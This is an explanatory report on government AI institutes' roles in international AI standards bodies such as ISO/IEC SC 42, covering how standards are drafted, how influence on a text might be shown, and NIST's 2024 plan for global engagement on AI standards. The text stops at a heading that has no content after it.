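# Government AI institutes in international standards bodies: what they contributed and what reached the published texts

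## Who writes international AI standards, and where do government institutes fit in?

Committees of experts nominated by their countries write international AI standards. The main committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its documents cover how an organisation should manage AI, what the basic terms mean, how to assess risk and, less often, how to test a system.

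Several governments also run institutes that work on AI. Some are old measurement and research bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are small and were founded since late 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. These institutes have no vote in SC 42, and most were founded after the best-known standards were nearly finished.

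### What counts as a standard

A standard is a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition comes from ISO and IEC's Guide 2, a vocabulary for standardisation, and NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) also uses it. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on important points and does not require unanimity.

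Government guidance can look very similar to a standard. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 after long and open consultation with companies and others, and organisations use it voluntarily, as they would a standard. The AI RMF may have influenced standards, but it is not one itself, because NIST settled the final text and issued it under its own name without a vote by national delegations.

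Unlike a law, a standard binds nobody on its own. Firms follow it because customers or auditors ask for it, or because a contract or a law refers to it (the EU's AI Act gives special legal weight to certain European standards). NIST argues that the voluntary model adapts faster as technology changes and leaves adopters room for their own circumstances. It concedes that most standards bodies do not track what happens to their standards after publication, and that sales and downloads only loosely indicate use.

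SC 42 publishes documents of different force:

- **An International Standard** needs the broadest agreement. Under ISO's rules, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. It can contain requirements, which let an auditor certify an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, does. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, has the same rank but contains only guidance, so there is nothing in it to certify against.
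- **A technical specification (TS)** can also contain requirements. Committees choose this form when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet get agreement on a full standard, and they approve it without the wider enquiry vote.
- **A technical report (TR)** only informs. It surveys a field or collects examples, and it has no requirements at all.

NIST describes technical reports and guidelines as quicker to produce than standards, less prescriptive and usually based on a less thorough consensus. SC 42's reports have informed later work, though not all of them led to a standard that can be put into operation. Documents sometimes progress towards becoming full standards. In 2022 SC 42 published ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification on measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers. By June 2026 the ISO project list showed a successor at the enquiry stage as a full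 International Standard, with regression, clustering and recommendation added to its scope. The type of document matters a good deal when crediting an institute, because text supplied for a technical report reaches a published document that contains no requirements.

### The committees

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, resolved to create SC 42 in 2017. ISO's technical management board left "societal concerns" out of the new committee's remit, and at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, SC 42 asked the board to include them. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022), the board agreed, and ISO and IEC finished ratifying the committee's creation that May.

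The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the secretariat, so it runs the committee's ballots, documents and meetings. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also from the United States, and his term ends at the end of 2027, according to ISO. Neither post carries an extra vote.

The drafting happens in working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an overview of the committee and its history, names five of them along with the country that each convener came from in November 2024:

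| Working group | Subject | Convener from |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including terminology and ISO/IEC 42001 | Canada |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness, including risk management | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |

SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees where their subjects overlap. One, with the software engineering committee SC 7, covers AI system testing. Others cover health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing and conformity assessment.

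The programme has grown quickly. An archived ISO page from December 2020 lists 6 published documents and 22 under development. *Artificial Intelligence* (Diab, 2024), a set of slides for the European standards body ETSI, lists 25 published and 35 active projects as of February 2024. ISO's project list for June 2026 has 43 published documents and 49 unfinished ones.

For most of its history, SC 42 has written about concepts, processes and governance. In June 2024, NIST classed only 3 of the committee's 28 published projects and 4 of its 33 unfinished ones as focused on measurement, and found none on measuring the effects of deployed AI systems on society. The newer institutes mainly test models, so their work does not fit easily with what the committee has usually written.

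#### Who votes

The members of SC 42 are countries, each represented by a national body, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom, KATS for Korea, JISC for Japan, SSC for Singapore and SCC for Canada. ISO and IEC follow a rule of one country, one vote, as Diab told ETSI, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. In early 2024 the committee had 39 participating members, which vote, and 25 observing members, which follow the work.

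National bodies differ in how close they are to government. ANSI is a private non-profit organisation, while KATS is a government agency. NIST describes the federal government as "simply one of many stakeholders and participants" in the American system. Some other governments pay for their delegations to attend and decide which standards they should develop.

A country forms its position in a mirror committee, a national group that follows the work of an international committee. The US mirror of SC 42 is INCITS/AI, and the British one is ART/1, which BSI runs. Members of the mirror committee read each draft, collect comments and agree how the national body should vote. They also nominate experts to the working groups, where people speak for themselves and argue over the wording.

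A scientist at a government institute who wants to change a clause can ordinarily try to persuade the mirror committee to send the change as a national comment, or join the working group as a nominated expert and argue for it there. In both groups, the scientist works alongside company employees. People NIST consulted for its 2024 plan said that most participants in AI standards bodies come from industry, chiefly from large technology firms.

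Organisations can also take part as liaisons, which lets them see documents and contribute to discussion but not vote. ISO's list of liaisons for SC 42 includes the European Commission, the OECD, ETSI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, but no safety institute.

#### The European bodies

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2020. CEN brings together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, and CENELEC does the same for electrotechnical work. JTC 21 adopts international standards where they suit European needs and writes others itself, including those the European Commission has requested for the AI Act. NIST notes that CEN and CENELEC sometimes limit participation by American and other non-European parties.

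JTC 21 takes much of its material from SC 42. The two committees cooperate under the Vienna Agreement, a general arrangement between ISO and CEN that lets one adopt the other's text or develop a standard in parallel. In late 2022, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *The Role of International Standards in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022) listed the terminology standard, the machine-learning framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the documents that JTC 21 was about to adopt. BSI posted for comment a proposal for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 23894 without modification. Anything an institute gets into an SC 42 text can therefore later appear in a European standard without further work by the institute.

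Companies, universities and government departments join ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, directly rather than through a national body. A ministry can therefore submit a document to ETSI as a member, which it cannot do in SC 42.

### One standard from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most often mentioned alongside NIST's framework. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses.

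SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019. In April 2020 it approved a justification study, which ISO requires before work starts on any new management system standard. The formal proposal then went to the national bodies for a vote. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology* presented the proposal to the British public under its original number. The proposal argued that organisations could use the standard to show that they had processes for dealing with problems such as biased training data, and that governments could build regulation on third-party certification. Its scope statement is very close to that of the published standard.

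**Working draft.** The committee finished approving the project on 26 August 2020, registered it as ISO/IEC 42001 and assigned it to WG 1, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). Marta Janczarski, listed under Canada, became its editor. At this stage, experts send in text and comments, the group decides what to accept, and the editor revises the draft accordingly. New material is easiest to add at this point because the structure is still open.

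By September 2021 the project had reached the committee draft stage. At this stage the draft goes to the national bodies, their mirror committees return comments, and the working group has to address every comment. Large changes are still possible, but they are harder to make because some countries may already be content with the text.

ISO/IEC 42001 reached the enquiry stage in November 2022, when it became a Draft International Standard. All national bodies can vote at this stage, and many consult the public first. BSI issued its copy for comment on 14 November, and its *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) lists ART/1 as the responsible committee. The deadline for comments was 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page of AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks AI standards.

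The last ballot on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the final draft. Countries can only accept or reject a final draft, and the working group no longer takes technical changes, only editorial corrections. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023.

ISO/IEC 42001 took three years and almost four months from registration to publication, and the advisory group had started ten months before registration. European adoption took longer still. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the European standard EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, came out in May 2026.

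### The institutes

NIST, the oldest of the American bodies, is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Most of its work is measurement science, and it does not issue ISO standards. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) coordinates the US government's work on AI standards, and NIST staff took part in standards committees long before anyone proposed a safety institute.

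The newer group began in Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute, inside NIST, the same month. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces this history, groups Japan's institute with the first two, and describes all three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate.

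| Body | Start | Parent or host | Who holds the vote in SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including ITL | 1901 | US Department of Commerce | ANSI |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced November 2023, renamed June 2025 | NIST | ANSI |
| UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | November 2023, renamed February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | BSI |
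| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | JISC |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre of 2022, designated May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | SSC |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | SCC |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | KATS |
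| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | None; the Commission is a liaison |

The EU AI Office only partly resembles the institutes. It has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, as they do, but it also enforces the AI Act. The EU was a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, along with Australia, France, Kenya and all the countries in the table. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced systems as the network's priorities, but not drafting standards in SC 42.

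Both founding members changed their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to dangers such as cyberattacks, crime and help with chemical or biological weapons. The US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the main government contact for companies that want their commercial models tested. Both institutes stayed within the same parent bodies. Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI.

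It is easy to credit the wrong body for standards work, partly because the word "standards" is used loosely. Araujo and colleagues count standards among the three core functions of the first institutes, alongside research and cooperation, but they use the term for guidelines and protocols in general, most of which would not qualify under the Guide 2 definition. They also list NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement among the US AI Safety Institute's publications. The plan itself credits the Department of Commerce, working with the State Department and other agencies, and directs enquiries to ITL. The attribution is understandable because the institute was part of NIST, but it credits a new body with an older one's work. The same mistake is easy to make with Korea, whose safety institute sits inside ETRI, a research organisation that dates from the 1970s.

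### Why the new institutes came too late for the first standards

No safety institute could have shaped ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 22989 as an institution, although people who later joined one may have worked on them earlier. The final vote on ISO/IEC 42001 opened on 6 October 2023, about four weeks before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and by then nobody could change the substance. Even the earliest forerunner, the British taskforce of April 2023, came three months after the UK deadline for comments on the enquiry draft. ISO/IEC 23894 was further along. SC 42 approved the project in February 2019, and the standard was already in its final vote when its adoption by JTC 21 was proposed. The terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, was published in July 2022.

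The delay also affected standards published well after 2023. SC 42 published 15 more documents between June 2024 and June 2026, but 13 of them were already on NIST's June 2024 list of unfinished projects, and all 13 had reached committee draft or a later stage. ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, is typical. In April 2022 SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a vote, and by June 2024 the text was at the enquiry stage. An institute could still have sent comments through its mirror committee, and some of those might have changed a clause, but they were unlikely to change the standard's scope or structure. The institutes were also short of people in their first year. Araujo and colleagues put the American one at around a dozen staff in October 2024.

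The argument from dates applies only to the bodies founded since 2023, not to NIST, which could have taken part from SC 42's first meeting. The argument also weakens as newer projects come up. Of the 49 unfinished projects on the ISO list in June 2026, 23 had not got beyond the working-draft stage. These include a technical specification on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a standard on the data to record when reporting AI incidents.

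## How can an institute's work get into a standard, and what would prove that it did?

An institute can influence a standard without a vote. It can send experts to the committees, comment on drafts, supply an editor or hand over a whole text. It can also publish work that a committee cites or that other people bring to the committee. Very little of this is visible in the published standard, so claims of influence usually need other evidence, which varies a lot in strength.

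### The routes into a text

An institute's work usually gets into a standard through people who take part in the mirror committee and the working groups. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, ITL gathers views from American stakeholders, works out a NIST position and shares it inside the standards bodies. An idea can change a good deal along the way, because the mirror committee may reword it and the working group may accept only part of it.

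Institutes can also comment on drafts in writing, but SC 42 normally receives the comments as coming from the country, not the institute. If a national body opens the enquiry draft to the public, as BSI did for ISO/IEC 42001, an institute can comment without sitting on any committee.

An institute's staff member can serve as editor of a draft or as convenor of a working group. A convenor runs the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus. Editors have some freedom over phrasing, particularly where the experts agree on a point but have not settled the wording. They also have to write in decisions they argued against. NIST supplies the editor of ISO/IEC 25870, a data schema for reporting AI incidents.

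An institute can get the most material into a draft at once by submitting a base text. The committee then edits the institute's document, and the parts nobody objects to tend to stay. The UK government did this with a cybersecurity code that became an ETSI standard, and NIST hopes to do the same with its zero drafts.

A committee can also cite an organisation's published work, whether or not the organisation has ever attended a meeting. MLCommons, a benchmark consortium that takes part in SC 42's work, reports that two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, refer to its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing methods.

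Finally, an expert from a company or university can read an institute's research and propose its method to a working group. According to NIST's 2024 plan, standards usually draw on such research and on government guidelines. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) saw an opportunity here for safety institutes, because their evaluations of AI models produce findings that committees could use. Fort described their standards work up to then as fairly limited. This route suits small institutes that cannot spare staff for years of meetings, but it is the hardest to trace, since the person who proposes the text need not mention where the idea came from.

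### Ranking the evidence

The list below orders kinds of evidence from weak to strong, by how directly each bears on whether the institute changed the text. A strong kind can still be unreliable in a particular case.

1. **Membership** of a mirror committee or working group shows that the institute could see drafts and speak about them. It does not show that anybody from the institute spoke, or that the others agreed.
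2. **Recorded comments** show what someone asked for and, if the record includes the committee's decision, whether they got it. ISO's comment form identifies the national body but not the member of the mirror committee who wrote the comment. Several countries may also ask for the same change.
3. **Editorship** shows long and close work on the text. It does not show that the ideas were the editor's. For a single clause, an accepted comment can be better evidence.
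4. **A citation in the bibliography** shows that the committee knew the document and considered it worth mentioning. Nobody has to follow a document in a bibliography, and the committee may have added it after settling the text.
5. **A normative reference** makes some or all of the cited document part of what a user must apply. The committee has then clearly adopted the content, but the reference does not reveal who proposed it or whether the institute played any part.
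6. **Matching text with a documented submission** shows that an institute offered particular words and that the committee published them. It is strong evidence if no earlier draft contained the words and the institute had not taken them from a source that the committee was also using.
7. **Testimony that the text would otherwise have differed** is the only item here that addresses what would have happened without the institute. A participant might recall that nobody else had raised the point, or that the group was about to decide the other way. Institute staff have an incentive to overstate their part, so a delegate who opposed the change makes a better witness.

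A dated submission, matching wording in the published standard and an independent witness would together come close to proving that an institute's work got into the standard. Even then, someone else might have proposed the same thing at the next meeting if the institute had not.

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, considers how to find out whether AI standards achieve goals such as innovation and trust. Lane recommends finding a comparison group, so that an evaluator can separate the effect of a standard from other changes over the same period. An institute's influence on a clause can hardly ever be tested this way, because the committee writes the standard only once, with the institute's experts either present or absent.

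### Why outsiders can rarely check

SC 42's working drafts, comments and minutes circulate inside the committee and its national mirror committees. The public typically sees an enquiry draft for a few weeks (seven for BSI's consultation on ISO/IEC 42001) and then the finished standard. By the enquiry stage, the experts have already made most of the choices an outsider would want to trace.

Many people cannot easily read the finished standard either. Fort calls international standard-setting "complex and murky" and notes that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall, because the two organisations rely on income from sales. Free previews usually end after the first few pages, well before the bibliography. Exceptions include ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, which AI Standards Hub lists as free to access.

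Standards also don't name their authors. The foreword to ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), attributes the document only to SC 42. The same is true of a draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). NIST counts this amendment among its contributions in its slides, but the draft doesn't show whether NIST suggested the new definition of "AI model", argued against it or worked on something else. The slides list 15 projects or series that NIST has contributed to and specify its role in only one, as editor.

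Most standards bodies do not track the impact of their standards, and Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring it. In February 2024, NIST's outside advisory committee recommended that NIST work with academics and the standards community to develop a method for measuring both the value of investing in standards and the effects of the standards themselves.

NIST drafted its own AI RMF much more openly. It released two full drafts in 2022 and announced in the second, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), that it would publish every comment. One reviewer, from the consultancy Avanade, objected to a sentence about AI risks needing "specific" consideration and asked whether "unique" would be better. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), describes the risks of AI systems as "in many ways unique". The comment may well have prompted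 that wording, but NIST had already written about "challenges unique to AI systems" elsewhere in the second draft, and other people may have made the same suggestion. Even this public record, which is far better than anything available for SC 42, doesn't establish where the word came from.

### A worked example: the definition of an AI system

Three well-known documents define an AI system in similar words. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the oldest, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, on 22 May 2019. ISO/IEC 22989 followed in July 2022 and NIST's AI RMF 1.0 in January 2023. The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023. The table breaks the definitions into their parts and includes the second draft of NIST's framework, because NIST changed the wording again before publication.

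| Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Outputs | Effect on environments | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Machine-based | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Influences real or virtual ones | Varying levels of autonomy |
| ISO/IEC 22989, July 2022 | Engineered | Human-defined | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Not mentioned | Varying levels of automation (in a note) |
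| AI RMF second draft, August 2022 | Engineered or machine-based | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Influences real or virtual ones | Varying levels of autonomy |
| AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 | Engineered or machine-based | A given set | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Influences real or virtual ones | Varying levels of autonomy |
| OECD, November 2023 | Machine-based | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Can influence physical or virtual ones | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness |

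Of the three cases, NIST's borrowing from ISO/IEC is the best documented. NIST's initial draft of the AI RMF, dated 17 March 2022, defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". ISO and IEC published their terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, on 19 July. In its second draft, released on 18 August, NIST replaced its definition with one it described as adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989:2022. NIST kept both credits in AI RMF 1.0.

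The credits make the phrases easy to sort by source. "Engineered" and "generate outputs such as" match ISO/IEC 22989, while "machine-based", "real or virtual environments" and "autonomy" match the OECD's text. NIST included both "engineered" and "machine-based", which are not quite synonyms, since Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* suggests that "engineered system" may be the broader term.

In this case, NIST took the wording from an international standard. Someone who knew only that NIST takes part in SC 42 and that the two definitions look alike could easily have concluded that the standard took its wording from NIST. NIST's experts may also have helped write the ISO/IEC definition before NIST borrowed it. Neither the credits nor the published standard can rule that out.

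NIST could have taken some of the OECD's phrases from US law instead. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directed NIST to write the framework, also defines AI as a "machine-based system" that influences "real or virtual environments". The Act's definition does not mention autonomy, though, so that word, like the credit, is evidence that NIST drew on the OECD.

The evidence that the OECD's definition of an AI system influenced ISO/IEC's is thinner. Both definitions include the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and describe AI systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy or automation. The OECD published its definition more than three years before ISO/IEC did. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most official definitions to the OECD, which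 had itself drawn on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

Sun and colleagues are probably right that the ISO/IEC definition of "AI system" came from the OECD's, since much of the wording is the same, but ISO/IEC 22989 does not confirm it. The standard gives sources for many borrowed definitions and notes even small changes to them. Its entry for "automation", for instance, cites an older ISO/IEC vocabulary and notes that "a process or equipment" was changed to "a process or system". The entry for "AI system" has no source note. Annex A, which Sun and colleagues cite, does mention the OECD, but it compares the two organisations' accounts of the AI life cycle, not their definitions of a system. The publication dates don't settle the question either, because SC 42 first met 13 months before the OECD adopted its text and SC 42's early drafts are not public.

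In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, changing "makes predictions" to "generate outputs such as predictions" and adding "content" to the list of outputs. ISO/IEC 22989 already had both features. The OECD also dropped "human-defined", as NIST had done ten months earlier. Judging by wording and dates alone, the OECD borrowed from both ISO/IEC 22989 and NIST.

The OECD gives different reasons. It added "content" to make clear that the recommendation covers generative AI. It changed the description of objectives because some systems have implicit objectives, which no programmer stated. A large language model, for example, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text. The OECD also wanted to align its definition with policy work in the European Union and Japan, and it does not mention ISO or NIST in its explanation. Different groups could have made these changes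 independently while updating an old definition to cover the same new technology.

Borrowing is still possible. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD's 2024 memorandum on the revised definition uses ISO/IEC's definition of a "model", so the OECD's drafters knew the standard by then. They also describe how the OECD and the EU influenced each other. The OECD took the draft AI Act into account when it revised its definition, and EU legislators then brought the final Act closer to the OECD's new wording.

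## What did NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement set out to do, and what became of it?

In July 2024 NIST published a plan, NIST AI 100-5, for how Americans should take part in AI standards work around the world. It ranked the topics that most needed standards and recommended actions to companies, universities and federal agencies. The plan had no budget, and its only deadline was for a report to the President. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the plan two days before that report was due. NIST still publishes the plan and uses its ranking of topics.

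### Where the plan came from

In section 11(b) of *EO 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish a plan for promoting and developing AI standards internationally. The plan was not to cover military or intelligence uses. The order suggested that the plan address terminology, data handling, the trustworthiness and verification of AI systems, and risk management. The Secretary had 180 days after establishing the plan to report to the President on priority actions taken under it.

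NIST had written a similar plan once before. Trump ordered that plan in February 2019, and NIST published it as *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) that August. It listed nine areas for standards, including terminology, metrics, safety and trustworthiness, and noted that work on trustworthiness was only beginning. It also described four levels at which a federal agency could engage with a standard: monitoring, participating, influencing and leading.

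The 2019 plan was mainly about what federal agencies should do. The 2024 plan builds on it, but NIST addressed the core recommendations to "U.S. stakeholders writ large", reasoning that the private sector leads U.S. standards work and that many of the actions would depend on it.

NIST began by asking for views in December 2023 and received more than 65 comments on AI standards. It held listening sessions with governments, businesses, academics and civil society groups, and released a draft on 29 April 2024. NIST revised the draft in response to 57 comments and a discussion with the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the public-private partnership attached to the new US institute. NIST's editorial board approved the final version on 25 July, one day before the 270-day deadline.

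### What industry wanted changed

NIST (2024) lists commenters that include OpenAI, Microsoft, Mastercard, Lockheed Martin, several trade associations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the campaign group Control AI.

ANSI (2024) compiled a single response from its members and asked for few changes. It praised the draft's support for open, consensus-driven processes and recommended that the government continue to prioritize standards that apply across many sectors. It also pointed NIST to the work under way in SC 42 and offered to help it reach American developers of sector-specific standards. ANSI had its own interest in the plan, since it runs SC 42's secretariat and holds the American vote.

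Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, supported the overall plan but wanted NIST to put more stress on the American model, in which government works with industry, and on the need for speed when dealing with other governments. It asked that any new government framework be consistent with the AI RMF. It also wanted standards to be "risk-based", with the strictest reserved for the AI uses with the highest risk and impact.

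Business Roundtable welcomed the draft's four characteristics of a good standard (context-specific, performance-based, human-centred and sensitive to societal considerations) and proposed adding a fifth, risk-based. NIST kept the four in the final text in July but did not add the fifth. The priority topics do include "Risk-based management of AI systems", but this concerns how organisations manage AI, not how strict standards should be.

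Business Roundtable wrote in its letter that standards bodies "should not get ahead of the science", and NIST warned in its July plan that a standard that tried to do so could be counterproductive or even technically incoherent. The association was endorsing an approach that the draft already took, so the similar wording isn't good evidence that the letter changed the plan.

### The four outcomes

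NIST wanted AI standards to be scientifically sound and easy to adopt. Most standards are voluntary, so they only work if organisations find them useful and practical. A general standard should therefore suit most sectors with little adaptation and be quickly available to users everywhere.

NIST also wanted standards to reflect the needs of people around the world. Many commenters had expressed great concern that low- and middle-income countries were largely missing from AI standards work. Small firms, universities and civil society groups were also poorly represented. NIST accepted that countries would disagree about which social concerns belong in a standard, and suggested starting from commitments governments had already made, such as human rights treaties.

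The third outcome was an open, transparent and consensus-driven process. The fourth was stronger international relationships. Experts who know each other from committees and exchanges can share information outside formal meetings, and NIST expected this to make agreement easier.

A standard could count as a success under the four outcomes without containing any American proposals. NIST thought that wide adoption depended on users seeing a standard as neutral, favouring no specific nation or technology.

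### How NIST ranked the topics

NIST sorted topics into three tiers using four criteria:

- whether experts and others widely recognised a well-defined need for an international standard
- whether global involvement would make the standard faster, better, more relevant or more widely adopted
- whether having the standard early would add a lot to its impact, for example because other standards would build on it
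- whether enough scientific work existed, or could be developed, to support it.

NIST applied the criteria qualitatively, without scores or weights, and said that a topic's urgency and readiness might need reassessment later. It also thought the standards community needed a more rigorous way to tell when a topic is ready.

The top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", has eight topics. A topic could qualify if just one part of it was ready, and NIST named parts that were not ready for most of the eight.

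| Top-tier topic | What could go ahead | What needed more study |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology and taxonomy | Terms for generative AI, fine-tuning, red-teaming and model openness | Nothing named |
| Measurement methods and metrics (TEVV) | Methods that apply to many kinds of test; testing for bias | Red-teaming protocols; effects on people in realistic settings; whether safeguards work |
| Origins of digital content | Recording a file's history in its metadata | Watermarking; detecting synthetic content |
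| Risk-based management | Updating and adapting existing frameworks and standards | How organisations should set and apply risk tolerances |
| Security and privacy | Defences against attacks specific to AI, among other topics | Nothing named |
| Transparency between developers, deployers and users | Model cards, data cards and lists of software components | Ways for users to report problems back to developers |
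| Training data practices | Data quality, formats and the management of changes | Nothing named |
| Incident response and recovery | What counts as an AI incident and how to share information about it | How to deal with different kinds of incident |

NIST put three topics in the second tier, where standards were needed but most of the subject was not ready for them. One was measuring the energy and other resources that AI models consume, which had no agreed methods. The other two had to wait for other standards. Conformity assessment checks whether somebody has met a standard, so that standard has to exist first. Shared test datasets need prior agreement on what to test and how.

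The third tier covered three topics that still needed significant foundational research. The first was interpretability and explainability, where researchers had proposed many techniques but had not established how useful they were, or for what. The second was the design of work shared between people and AI systems. The third topic, which is missing from the plan's executive summary, was comparing the performance and energy efficiency of AI hardware.

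#### Why terminology was ready and red-teaming was not

Red-teaming appears twice in the top tier. NIST thought experts could already standardise the term's meaning, but that the protocols for red-teaming might need further work.

Experts can settle a definition largely by agreeing on it, and they already had several sources to draw on. ISO/IEC 22989 covered the older vocabulary, and SC 42 had begun an amendment for newer terms. Definitions had also come from academic papers, the OECD and an EU-US council on trade and technology. NIST expected quick benefits because many other standards, policies and regulations rely on the same terms.

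A testing protocol needs agreement, but it also needs evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure, which researchers call construct validity. This evidence has to come before the standard, because once the standard exists, firms will cite a good result as a reason to trust a system. Construct validity is hard to show for red-teaming because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access to the system. If a team finds no serious flaw, the system may be safe, or the team may not have looked hard enough.

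NIST's general position was that standards written before the science is settled tend to be poor, and it listed red-teaming as an example of a protocol that might not be ready. It also recognised that a late standard can arrive after the technology has moved on, or after the leading firms have built their own practices into the market. NIST therefore wanted faster study of the parts that were not ready. By June 2026, SC 42 was already in the early stages of developing a technical specification on red-teaming.

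#### The shortage of measurement standards

SC 42's record helps explain why testing ranked so high. Only 7 of the 61 published and unfinished projects that NIST counted in June 2024 focused on measurement. Those seven dealt with classification performance, the robustness of neural networks, data quality, language processing and the benchmarking of quality characteristics.

The count depends on what "measurement" means. NIST did not name the seven projects, but its list of subjects fits three published documents (ISO/IEC TS 4213 and the two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 on neural networks) and four unfinished ones. If those are the seven, the count leaves out a published guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems and two unfinished projects, one on testing AI systems and one on verification and validation. Adding those three makes 10 of 61, still only about one in six.

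This shortage affected the other kinds of standard too. NIST argued that frameworks for managing risk were especially important while there were no good metrics, since nobody can write a standard that sets a required level of performance without them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, can require an organisation to have a process for assessing risk, but another document would have to specify how to measure whether a safeguard works.

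### The recommended actions

NIST divided its recommendations into three groups. Each began with suggestions for everybody, such as sharing tools that help people apply a standard, running a "roadshow" about standards at AI conferences, and building a worldwide scientific network of AI standards experts. NIST then listed a total of 21 priority actions for the federal government and suggested which agencies should lead them.

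| Group | Federal actions | Examples and suggested agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standards work and the research behind it | 7 | Allocate resources to priority projects (NIST, Homeland Security, Food and Drug Administration); direct research to priority topics (National Science Foundation, Energy, Defense, Health and Human Services, National Institutes of Health, NIST) |
| Wider participation, at home and abroad | 9 | Hold periodic meetings of government standards experts (NIST); translate key documents (NIST, State); use foreign aid to train participants from partner countries (State, USAID, Trade and Development Agency, International Trade Administration) |
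| Global alignment on the role of standards | 5 | Agree shared principles in diplomatic statements (State, Commerce); coordinate better between agencies, for example through standards attachés (State, Commerce, USAID) |

In the third group, NIST saw value in crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework to those of another, but considered an international standard more efficient and durable where one was possible. It also advised Americans to prefer international standards over national or regional ones where applicable, and to urge other countries to do the same.

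In the plan, NIST suggested itself as a lead for 13 of the 21 actions, the State Department for 11, and the US AI Safety Institute for none. The institute appears in only one action, in which NIST asked the State Department, the National Science Foundation and the International Trade Administration to include standards in their discussions with other countries, including in partnerships formed with the institute. The plan is therefore poor evidence that the government expected the institute to do much drafting in standards bodies.

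### Did the actions have dates, money or measures?

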